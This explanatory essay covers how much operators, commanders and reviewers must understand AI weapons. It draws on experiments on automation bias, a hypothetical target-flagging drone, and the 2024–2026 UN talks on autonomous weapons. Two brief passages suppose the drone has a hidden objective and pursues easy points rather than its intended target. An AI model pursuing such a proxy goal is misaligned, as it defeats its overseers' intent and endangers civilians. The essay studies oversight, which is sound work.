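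Seeing the two separate assessments made people follow the advice more when the assessments agreed, and made no difference when they disagreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate in both cases, so agreement was no evidence that the AI was right. Outside the experiment, agreement between two sources is often good evidence, so the participants' habit was not foolish. But the drone's camera and thermal sensor could both mistake a milk tanker for a fuel truck, because the tanker has the same shape and is hot from a long drive.

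*Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites research suggesting that explanations can also help by showing where the AI's reasoning differs from the person's. If the operator has noticed the dairy's name and the screen shows that the drone didn't use that part of the picture, the operator has a specific reason to overrule it. Highlighting the tank, which the operator had also noticed, would more likely just reassure them.

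### Which kinds of understanding improve decisions

The evidence is strongest that people decide better when they know where a system fails and can recognise such a case when it appears. Players in the assembly-line game earned more as they learned which objects their AI adviser got wrong. In Mercado's experiment with unmanned vehicles, people shown what the software was unsure about rejected more of its bad plans. The note about the apartment layouts also helped by directing attention to a doubtful case. None of these people needed to know how the software produced its answers.

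Understanding the reasons for a particular output has improved decisions under narrower conditions. The LSAT experiment suggests that it helps when people can check the reasons. When they can't, explanations often just lead them to follow the system more, so whether their decisions improve depends on whether they were following it too little or too much.

There is less evidence that knowing a system's general method helps people decide. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants could predict the two-feature model's outputs well, but this did not improve their own estimates. Winikoff's experiment shows only that some people like contrastive explanations and trust the system more. These explanations may also help people decide, but testing that would require wrong outputs as well as right ones.

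These experiments did not test whether knowing a system's purpose improves decisions. In all of them, participants knew what the AI was supposed to do, and the AI had no hidden objective, unlike the drone that lingers over the barracks. Most participants also spent only minutes or hours on the task. A drone operator may spend months with one system and know far more about trucks than an online worker knows about apartments.

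An army could reduce this uncertainty by testing its own operators. It could give one group two days of lessons on how the network works and a second group two days of practice with incorrect flags, then send both on the same simulated missions. The results so far suggest that practice would help more. The army should record how often each group follows correct and incorrect flags, because an end-of-course questionnaire might favour the lessons.

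## What operators, commanders and reviewers are required to understand

Operators rely on what other people found out earlier and passed on. Practice with incorrect flags would not help the drone's operator much if the army had approved the drone for the wrong job, or if the commander had sent it out in weather that nobody had tested it in. Laws and military policies increasingly require the people who approve, deploy and operate these systems to understand them, but often don't specify what kind of understanding each person needs or by when.

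*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) proposes four conditions for a person to oversee an AI system effectively. The person needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable *epistemic access* to the relevant aspects of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Epistemic access means being in a position to know what they need to know for the job. An operator lacks causal power if they can see that a flag is wrong but can't recall the patrol, and lacks epistemic access if they can recall the patrol but see only a red box. At the end of a twelve-hour shift, an operator may have both and still lack the self-control to use them.

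The relevant aspects of the situation include more than the machine. For example, a drone operator benefits greatly from knowing that there is a dairy at the end of the valley, which isn't in any manual for the drone.

Much of this knowledge comes from other people. For *Explainable AI: roles and stakeholders, desirements and challenges* (2023), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues interviewed mid-career and senior professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. The interviewees needed access to engineers and vendors they trusted to form a satisfying picture of a system. They wanted to know how it fails and misleads as much as how it works. Some also had to understand it well enough to explain it to others, as the drone's commander must when a general asks whether to buy more drones.

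Only about half of the interviewees said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. Interviews show what people want, which may not improve their decisions. But the interviewees' interest in failures fits the experiments, in which people made better decisions when they knew where a system goes wrong.

### From approval to investigation

| Who | Must know by | What they must know | From what material |
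|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who approves the drone | Before the army adopts it, and again after a major update | What it is for, and what it can and cannot do | Specification, training records, trial results, the manufacturer's engineers |
| Commander | Before each mission | Whether it suits this valley, how many flags will be wrong, what limits to set | The reviewer's findings, weather forecasts, intelligence about traffic, reports of earlier missions |
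| Operator | Before take-off for its weak spots, within seconds for each flag | What it is doing, what it will do next, which flags to doubt, how to stop it | Training, the manual, the screen |
| Reviewer who investigates | Weeks after the incident | Why it flagged the tanker, and what the operator and commander knew | Logs, stored pictures, the exact software version, interviews |

Information can get lost between any two rows, as it did between Patriot's testers and its crews.

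Many countries have a legal duty to carry out the first review. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewer therefore needs to know how the weapon will behave in those circumstances, and an explanation of a single output will rarely be enough.

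The milk tanker drone may need such a review even though it only flags vehicles. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article by the lawyer Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, gives a reason. On 4 September 2026 the experts in Geneva agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by an operator.

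Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated", which Sari takes to mean components the weapon needs to work. Under the new wording, a sensor might count as part of a weapon system merely because it can feed information to one. If the drone could send its flags straight to a missile battery, a state might have to review the drone too.

Linking systems in a network would make the reviewer's job much harder. Sari observes that circumstances may determine which sensor finds a target and which software confirms it, so it may be impossible to predict the combination. The drone and the battery might each do well in separate tests, but the battery's software might treat every flag as certain, including one the drone gave a confidence of 60%.

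Approvals also go out of date when weapons are modified. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the 18 December version of the draft used by the Geneva group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. It recommends a new review when a modification significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. The United States later proposed a narrower rule, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks. Under that proposal, states would review a modification only if it could make all use of the weapon unlawful or substantially change the circumstances in which its use is lawful.

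Both rules are hard to apply to learned software, because engineers may not know how much a modification matters until they have tested it. Bansal and colleagues found that retraining can introduce new errors even when it improves overall performance. The army would therefore have to test every new version of the drone's software just to decide whether it needed a legal review.

The commander can partly make up for missing knowledge by setting limits. The December draft recommends limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements so that the people responsible can "adequately" anticipate and control a weapon's effects. But such limits do not make a bad weapon acceptable. Suppose the army armed the drone and let it fire at whatever it flagged. In the valley where 49% of flags are right, a limit of ten engagements per flight would still lead to about five strikes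 on civilian vehicles. The commander could predict this harm quite accurately and limit it, but the legal duty to distinguish civilian from military targets would almost certainly rule out the flight.

What the investigator can learn depends largely on decisions that engineers made years earlier. If the drone stores only a label and a score, nobody can look at the picture and see the mud on the tanker. Keeping the pictures would take little storage, since six hours of video at eight megabits a second takes up about 22 gigabytes. The army would also have to keep a copy of every version of the software, so that the investigator could run the tanker's picture through the version the drone was using rather than a later one.

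Investigators also need records about people. A dated record of what each Patriot crew had learned would have helped Hawley determine what the Army had told the crews.

### American, European and British rules

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It calls for training and doctrine that help operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a system's autonomy in realistic conditions. It also calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand and that give feedback on the system's status.

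"Capabilities and limitations" covers the knowledge that has helped people most in experiments. "Functioning" is less clear. It could mean knowing how the drone's network processes a picture, or knowing that the drone always flies to the nearest vehicle it hasn't examined, which an instructor can teach in a minute. The phrase doesn't require anyone to know why the drone raised a particular flag.

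A U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682), would go further by requiring weapons to give operators enough information about "weapon system status and decision logic" to understand, oversee and control them. Weapons would also have to record target selection data, decision logic and the operator's actions, so that reviewers could later check whether the military had followed the rules. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the bill on 4 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Armed Services Committee.

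The bill does not define decision logic. For the hand-written rule about length and markings, the logic is the rule itself. For the drone's network, the manufacturer might offer a general description of the software, a highlighted patch on each picture, or a file recording the activity of every unit. The file would be the most complete record but the least useful to an operator with five seconds to decide. A highlighted patch is quicker to read but may misrepresent how the network reached its decision or distract the operator. The duty also applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", so a manufacturer could argue that nothing better than a general description was practicable.

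Other parts of the bill are more precise. It would require regular assessments of whether commanders and operators can identify targets without the machine. This matters because people who are good at a task seem to be better at overruling a system that gets it wrong. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision before the military could field it. The certificate would have to cover retesting after any significant software update or change in operational environment, which would presumably include a move from farmland to desert.

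The director would also have to publish testing standards within 18 months, including benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together. A weapon that performs well by itself could still score poorly if its crew accepts its mistakes. Training would continue with each software update, and a central database would collect reports of incidents and near misses, as in aviation safety reporting. One crew's report might then reach other crews before they encounter the same problem.

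The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, but it deals with similar problems in civilian life. Under the Act, software that ranks job applicants is generally a high-risk system, and three of its articles cover three different people:

- Article 13 concerns the employer. The software's provider must make it transparent enough for the employer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its intended purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could create risks.
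- Article 14 concerns the person who oversees the software. That person must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it.
- Article 86 concerns the rejected applicant, who may ask the employer for a clear explanation of the software's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken".

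The last of these may give the applicant less than it appears to. An employer might say that the software ranked the applicant fortieth and that the company interviewed only the top ten. That explains the company's decision but not the software's ranking, and courts may have to decide whether the applicant can demand more. Under the Act, Articles 13 and 14 were originally due to apply to such software from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest.

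Britain's Ministry of Defence made understanding one of five ethical principles in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). Relevant individuals must "appropriately" understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and designers must build in ways to make this possible. The ministry adds that complete transparency about the workings of every system is neither desirable nor practicable. The principle is broad enough to cover every kind of understanding, but an officer deciding what to teach a drone operator will need something more specific.

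| Phrase | Where it appears | Kind of understanding | Who must have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Capabilities, and limitations" | Directive 3000.09 | What the system can and cannot do | Operators and commanders |
| "Functioning" | Directive 3000.09 | How it works in general, or what it will do next | Operators and commanders |
| "Status" | Senate bill | What it is doing now | Operators |
| "Decision logic" | Senate bill | Why it gave an output, or how it works in general | Operators, and reviewers through records |
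| "Intended purpose" | AI Act, Article 13 | What it is for | The organisation that uses it |
| "Capacities and limitations" | AI Act, Article 14 | What it can and cannot do | The person who oversees it |
| "Main elements of the decision" | AI Act, Article 86 | Why the organisation made the decision | The person affected |
| "Appropriately" understood | British principles | Any | "Relevant individuals" |

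None of these phrases comes with the kind of time limit or pass mark that Zhu and colleagues want organisations to write down. The phrases also refer to purpose as the designers state it, so someone could meet the requirement by knowing the system's intended purpose, without noticing that the drone pursues easy points rather than the barracks.

### The UN text on autonomous weapons

The Geneva group's drafts from 2024 to 2026 differ on whether a rule should describe the weapon or the people who use it. The November 2024 draft named four qualities of the weapon: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The campaign group Article 36 welcomed all four in its briefing *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*, but objected that the draft did not clearly require the people who use a weapon to "adequately understand" it and what it might do in a particular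 setting.

One serious gap was that the engineers who tested a drone could find it highly predictable while the commander had never seen their results.

The draft of December 2025 no longer contained the four words and dealt instead with what people know. It would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as required by international humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of war. Under the draft, states should ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, by testing it and by training operators and those in the chain of command. States should also provide "understandable human-machine interfaces".

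These clauses cover the approving reviewer, the commander and the operator reasonably well, but the investigator less well. The draft requires states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may have broken the law. However, it omits traceability, so it does not require the weapon to keep any records for investigators to examine.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes participants asking, before the group's March 2026 session, for earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability to be restored. At that session, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) argued that people can adequately understand a weapon's effects only if it has all four qualities. It also warned that simulations give only an indication of how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, and cannot reliably test more complex ones. That may be too sweeping, since simulations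 can expose failures that field trials miss, but a good result in a simulator is weak evidence of how a weapon will behave in real conditions.

The four qualities were back by July, and the International Committee of the Red Cross supported them in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It argued that the qualities, together with the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. It also wanted to retain both testing in realistic and variable environments and the requirement that a weapon identify, select and engage targets in an "adequately" predictable and reliable way.

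The group debated the four qualities on 2 September, two days before its deadline. Pakistan's delegate gave the clearest argument for keeping them, linking each to a task someone must perform. A person can judge in advance whether using a weapon will be lawful only if its behaviour can be anticipated (predictability). That judgment is meaningful only if the weapon then consistently behaves as anticipated (reliability). Without traceability and explainability, nobody can properly investigate afterwards or hold an individual accountable.

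Russia, which spoke before Pakistan, said it was unclear what several of these terms meant or how anyone would apply them, and that agreeing to them without definitions would be a problem. The United Arab Emirates supported adequate predictability and reliability but said the group had no agreed definitions of explainability, traceability and predictability. Turkey objected that the latest draft had dropped the word "adequately". It said the draft, read literally, demanded a guarantee that nobody can give for a complex system, whether a person or software operates it. This objection is fair, especially for learned software. The drone's makers can show that its error rate in snow is probably below 1%, but not that it will never make an error there.

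The United States had a more basic objection. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that "there should not be an abstract requirement to understand the weapon system", because international humanitarian law contains no such rule. The country's own directive calls for training in a system's functioning, capabilities and limitations, but the directive is a policy that the Pentagon can change, and the delegation was resisting a general international standard that was not tied to existing law. It proposed instead that testing should ensure that people can understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects and use it in compliance with the rules on attack.

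On this view, understanding matters only because it helps people obey the law. Pakistan argued that people cannot obey the law without understanding. The two positions are similar in that both would require a commander to know how often the drone is wrong in a valley full of tractors. They differ more over the investigator, who needs to understand an attack afterwards, when it is too late to affect whether it was lawful.

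The next morning, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that "an understanding is difficult to ensure". The text would therefore ensure that the weapon *can* be understood. This wording was very close to the American proposal of the day before.

The Patriot losses show how much this small change could matter. Testers knew that Patriot confused aircraft with missiles, but nobody taught this to the crews, who could have understood it. Their ignorance would have broken a rule that people must understand a weapon's limitations, but arguably not a rule that they must be able to understand them. The earlier draft also called for training, which would close much of the gap between the two rules if instructors passed on what the testers had found.

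The revised draft kept predictability, reliability and traceability but dropped explainability. According to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon, Chile put its concern about this on record but accepted the draft as a whole. Stop Killer Robots said it did not understand why the word had been removed, since explainability had always been one of the measures to ensure that people sufficiently understand how a system works.

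A speaker from Nottingham University tried to address the complaint about unclear terms by defining each one. Traceability would mean recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Reliability would mean the probability that the weapon functions correctly. Predictability would mean being able to anticipate its outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions, and explainability would mean understanding them. This definition of explainability is so wide that it could cover almost everything in the grid for the drone, which may partly explain why delegations found the word hard to accept.

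Losing explainability probably harms the investigator less than one might expect, provided that the weapon keeps full records. An investigator with the tanker's picture, the score and a copy of the software could test the effect of the mud even if the drone had produced no explanation at the time, but the score alone would not be enough. Access to the software may be harder to get. When Turkey agreed to join the consensus on 4 September, it said that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. It also said that the text created no new legal obligations.

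The group adopted its report that evening. The following week, In den Bosch presented it to delegates in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". He did not mention predictability, reliability or traceability. Austria's delegate regretted that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), similarly found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but thought it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

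The report recommends that states endorse the group's elements at the weapons convention's review conference in November 2026 and decide by consensus how the group might continue its work, according to the same United Nations transcript. The group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the report leaves open whether any eventual rules would be legally binding. Whoever turns the elements into rules will also have to decide who must be able to understand a weapon, because a limitation that only the manufacturer's engineers can understand is of little use to a commander planning a flight.

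## Whether a good test record can replace knowledge of the reasons

Suppose people have checked 1,000 of the drone's flags in the valley where it usually flies and found 40 wrong, and nobody knows why. Some writers think a commander can responsibly use a system with a record like this, and others think someone must also know the reasons for its outputs.

The argument for relying on the record goes roughly as follows:

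- People who use a system need to know how often it is wrong, and in what conditions.
- Tests in those conditions can tell them, even if nobody knows what causes the errors.
- Demanding reasons can do harm, either by ruling out more accurate systems or by making people overconfident.
- A good enough record can therefore replace knowledge of the reasons.

The opposing argument rests on what a record leaves out:

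- A record covers only conditions like those in the tests.
- A commander has to judge this attack, not the average one.
- An investigator has to find the cause of an error.
- Since an error rate does none of this, it cannot replace knowledge of the reasons.

### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Lithium has steadied patients' moods since the mid-twentieth century, and researchers still aren't sure why. Doctors used both drugs because they had evidence that they worked.

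Medical explanations have sometimes been less reliable than evidence from testing. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed that taking more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

Defenders of opaque medical AI conclude that hospitals should choose the most accurate system and use it only for tasks they have tested it on. If an opaque network misses 5 cancers in 100 and a readable model misses 8, a hospital that insists on the readable model will miss 3 more in every 100.

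The restriction to tested tasks matters. One neural network, trained on hospital records, rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The rating was correct because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home could have sent home some of the patients in most danger. A high accuracy score would not have revealed this problem. Somebody had to notice that the network associated asthma with low risk.

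The dispute continues in medicine. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors who work with AI more accurate. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all opaque medical AI.

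The comparison with medicine is weaker for weapons because an army may never learn what was in a distant truck, whereas doctors usually find out whether a patient recovered. Published test results could also help an enemy evade a weapon, while publishing a drug's trial results doesn't make the drug less effective. An enemy who learned that the drone rarely flags vehicles with a dairy's name on them could paint that name on their own trucks.

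### Whether explanations help the people who use a weapon

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, makes a similar case for weapons. Many autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, contain no AI, and soldiers can use them responsibly if they know when they will and won't work. For opaque AI, Wood thinks explanations are valuable mainly to the engineers who design a system or work out what went wrong with it. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations. A supervisor in combat has little time to read them, and an explanation short enough to be usable will probably omit some of the subtle factors behind the output.

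Wood also worries that explanations could make armies careless. Officers might assume that anyone trained on one system can handle a similar one, or treat explainability as a "check box" that makes a weapon acceptable. Wood does not test these predictions, but they fit the experiments in which explanations led people to follow an AI's advice more often, whether or not it was right.

Wood would rather give each system a handler who has long trained with it. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by Buddy, the family dog, including the kind that means Buddy has found food and needs to go on the lead. Telling a stranger that this sniffing is faster and more frantic would not help much, because the stranger doesn't know how Buddy normally sniffs.

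This is a good argument that a user can do without knowing the reasons, but it doesn't show that a test record is enough. The handler has months of experience that no table of error rates contains. Such experience with a drone can also lose its value overnight if a software update changes the mistakes it makes, whereas Buddy is unlikely to change so suddenly.

Explanations may also help users indirectly. Wood considers giving soldiers explanations before a mission and objects that a list of everything a weapon might encounter would be too long or incomplete. But a commander might need only one line in the manual, such as "often wrong about vehicles with muddy markings". Engineers could write that line only after learning why the drone had made earlier mistakes.

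### What a record leaves out

In *AI, the Box, and the Black* (Lieber Institute, West Point, 2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks whether good test results are enough. A system might reach right answers for wrong reasons, and the same logic might later produce a disastrously wrong answer.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a case in which researchers found that their network for reading X-rays was picking up on the word "portable" in some images. The word described the X-ray machine, not the patient, so such a network could do well in tests and then fail when a hospital bought new machines.

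Boothby accepts that people make mistakes too, but points out that others can usually understand a human mistake and learn from it. With an opaque system, they may be unable to do this in time, or at all. Boothby nevertheless thinks commanders are entitled to assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful, as long as they use them within the limits set by the legal review and the accompanying documents.

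This lets a commander rely on the reviewer's work but makes the review very hard. Boothby says testers must list every factor that can make a system go wrong, including bias, hacking and manufacturing faults, and test for all of them. Nobody could be sure that such a list was complete.

The law of war requires commanders to distinguish civilians from military targets, to take precautions, and not to attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that commanders can't properly verify a target without knowing what information led the system to recommend it. He says they also need to know what military advantage and civilian harm the system took into account, because the value of destroying the same target can change as the war develops.

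This argument is strongest when a commander has little evidence besides the system's output. According to Sullivan, Israeli officials credited an AI system called the Gospel with raising the number of targets that could be identified in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. An officer who reviewed 100 targets in a ten-hour shift would have six minutes for each, which leaves little time to gather other evidence.

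Facts about a target are different from a system's reasons for selecting it. If a drone flags a truck and a patrol sees the truck pumping fuel into tanks, the commander has good evidence that it is a military target, even if nobody knows why the drone flagged it. A commander who must judge a particular attack therefore needs evidence about the target, and the drone's reasons are only one possible source of that evidence.

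The campaign group Article 36 wants to prohibit weapons that their operators cannot effectively understand. In the group's podcast *Predictability & understanding technology*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) propose that before using a weapon, the user must be able to explain what external conditions would trigger it to apply force. The user doesn't have to be a programmer, just as people don't have to know how the software works to hold an online call. But the speakers think a weapon might be unacceptable if engineers have trained it to recognise tanks and don't know which features it responds to, because the user can then say only that it will attack things that look like tanks.

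Their test has something in common with the argument for relying on a record, because it concerns the conditions outside the weapon, and trials can reveal many of these without anyone examining the network. A user might learn from trials that the weapon attacks tanks and, at dusk, combine harvesters. But the user can't learn from them whether it would also attack something that never appeared in the trials.

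### Models that people can read from the start

Rudin thinks people are often wrong to assume that they must choose between an accurate model and a readable one. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It is proprietary and uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts another arrest within two years for:

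- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

Rudin explains why accurate models that people can read may exist in many fields. When data are limited, many different models may fit them almost equally well, and a large enough set of these models will probably include a readable one.

A readable model also makes it easier to use information from outside the model. COMPAS's inputs don't include how serious the current crime is, but a judge who can't see inside it may not know this, and so may not know whether to adjust the score. Similarly, a drone operator who reads a dairy's name on a truck doesn't know whether the lettering has already affected the network's output.

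Pictures are harder than criminal records because they don't come as a short list of meaningful facts. Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of their training images and base the label on the similarities. The drone's screen might show that the side of the milk tanker resembled the side of a particular fuel truck. This comparison would be part of the calculation that produced the label, whereas a separate explanation may misdescribe that calculation. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones from which researchers built them. However, the network also learns how to measure similarity, so the operator might still not know why it treated the two trucks as similar.

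Rudin suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may use an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. An army could easily accept this rule, since it would lose no accuracy. But the rule doesn't settle what to do if the readable drone gets 6 flags in 100 wrong and the opaque one gets 4. Under Rudin's weaker proposal, organisations introducing opaque models would have to report how accurate readable ones are, so the army would at least know the difference in accuracy.

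### What a user must know at activation

People also disagree about *when* they need to understand a weapon. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) covers weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. This excludes the drone as it stands, because a person decides what to do about each flag. The ICRC's argument would apply to an armed version that fired at whatever it flagged:

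1. People, not machines, must determine whether an attack is lawful.
2. Once someone activates the drone, it selects and attacks targets without anyone intervening.
3. The commander must therefore make the legal judgment before activation, and it must cover every strike the drone might carry out, across the whole area and for as long as it is active.
4. This is possible only if the commander strictly limits what the drone may attack, where and for how long, and understands what could trigger a strike.

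The ICRC wants users to understand the weapon's sensors, its target profile (the features it uses to recognise a target) and how weather, darkness or enemy deception might affect it. Using the weapon without understanding it well enough to anticipate its effects would be "blind firing". The ICRC compares this understanding to knowing whether GPS or a laser guides a bomb, since smoke can interfere with a laser.

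Taken literally, the requirement is that every possible strike be lawful, which no one can guarantee. If each of 50 strikes had a 1% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle by mistake, the chance of no mistakes would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Elsewhere the ICRC uses a less demanding standard, under which the user must be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate. A test record could help the user meet that standard, but the ICRC clearly expects more than an error rate.

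In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) objects that the commander cannot complete the judgment as early as activation. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and Sari argues that this duty concerns the specific person or object they are about to attack. When the commander activates the armed drone, there is no specific vehicle to verify yet. Sari divides the duty into four parts, which people and the drone would share.

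| Part of the duty | Before activation, people | After activation, the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Study the area and its traffic | Photographs a vehicle |
| Assess its reliability | Choose the score that counts as a match | Compares the vehicle's score with that level |
| Decide the legal status | Decide that military fuel trucks are lawful targets | Applies that decision |
| Confirm the specific target | Cannot do this yet | Matches this vehicle to the profile |

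Sari argues that if machines could never carry out any part of a legal assessment, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful, and the ICRC does not accept that conclusion. Sari also thinks the ICRC contradicts itself by saying that attackers generally may not classify objects as military targets in advance.

The ICRC has a partial answer to this. It makes some exception for objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because their status is fairly stable. It wants to restrict autonomous weapons to such targets. A commander could then decide in advance that enemy tanks are lawful targets and use the weapon only where there are no civilians. But the weapon would still have to determine whether the object in front of it is a tank, so Sari is right that people can't complete the verification beforehand.

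Sari would not let armies delegate this task freely, arguing that the law requires people to take part if they can feasibly verify targets more reliably than the machine, other things being equal. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari's shorter version of the argument, adds that an army may delegate a verification task only if the operator can anticipate how the system will perform and account for its performance afterwards. Sari based this condition on a UN draft that still required explainability.

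The word "how" can mean how well the drone will perform or by what method. A good record may be enough to anticipate the first, but to anticipate the second, the operator needs to know something about the reasons. Accounting for an error afterwards is more demanding on either reading, because an error rate doesn't identify the cause of any particular error.

### Familiar ground, new ground and an inquiry

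Suppose the unarmed drone returns to the familiar valley in the same season, with the same software and similar traffic. The test record is enough in this case, because tests can reveal the error rate without revealing the causes. The commander can expect about 4 flags in 100 to be wrong and plan the patrols accordingly.

A more detailed record can sometimes also help the commander judge a particular flag. Suppose the operator can read a dairy's name on a flagged truck, and the army has recorded a dairy's name on 12 of the 40 trucks flagged wrongly and 1 of the 960 flagged correctly. Only one in 13 such flags was right, or about 8%, compared with 96% of all flags. The commander has good reason to doubt this flag without knowing how the network produced it. But no army can keep such counts for every detail of a truck, so it would have to send a patrol to look at an unusual truck.

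A test record covers only conditions like those tested, so the record from the valley is not enough to predict how the system will perform in the desert. Suppose most of the false flags in the valley came in the days after rain. A commander who knew only this pattern would expect fewer in a desert, where it rarely rains. But if a reviewer had found that mud on the markings caused the false flags, the commander would have reason to expect that dust might cause them too.

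Knowing the cause would not tell the commander how many flags would be wrong, and heat haze might cause errors that nobody had seen. The surgeons who removed too much tissue also had a plausible theory. The army should therefore test the drone in the desert before relying on it. It should use what it knows about causes to choose the tests, for example by including dusty milk tankers. Until then, an armed version would probably fail both the ICRC's standard and Sari's, because nobody could adequately anticipate what it would attack.

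Suppose a patrol acts on the wrong flag and injures the tanker's driver. If an investigator must find the cause of the error, the test record can't replace knowledge of the system's reasons. The record shows that such errors happen, but not whether this one came from a known weakness, a faulty update or enemy interference. Wood recommends explanations for this kind of troubleshooting.

The investigator should also look beyond the software. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Wood argues that the cause was poor cooperation between units and between the crew and their combat system, not opacity. In the tanker case, the investigator might find that mud had caused the network's error and that the commander had sent the drone out after heavy rain despite a warning in the manual.
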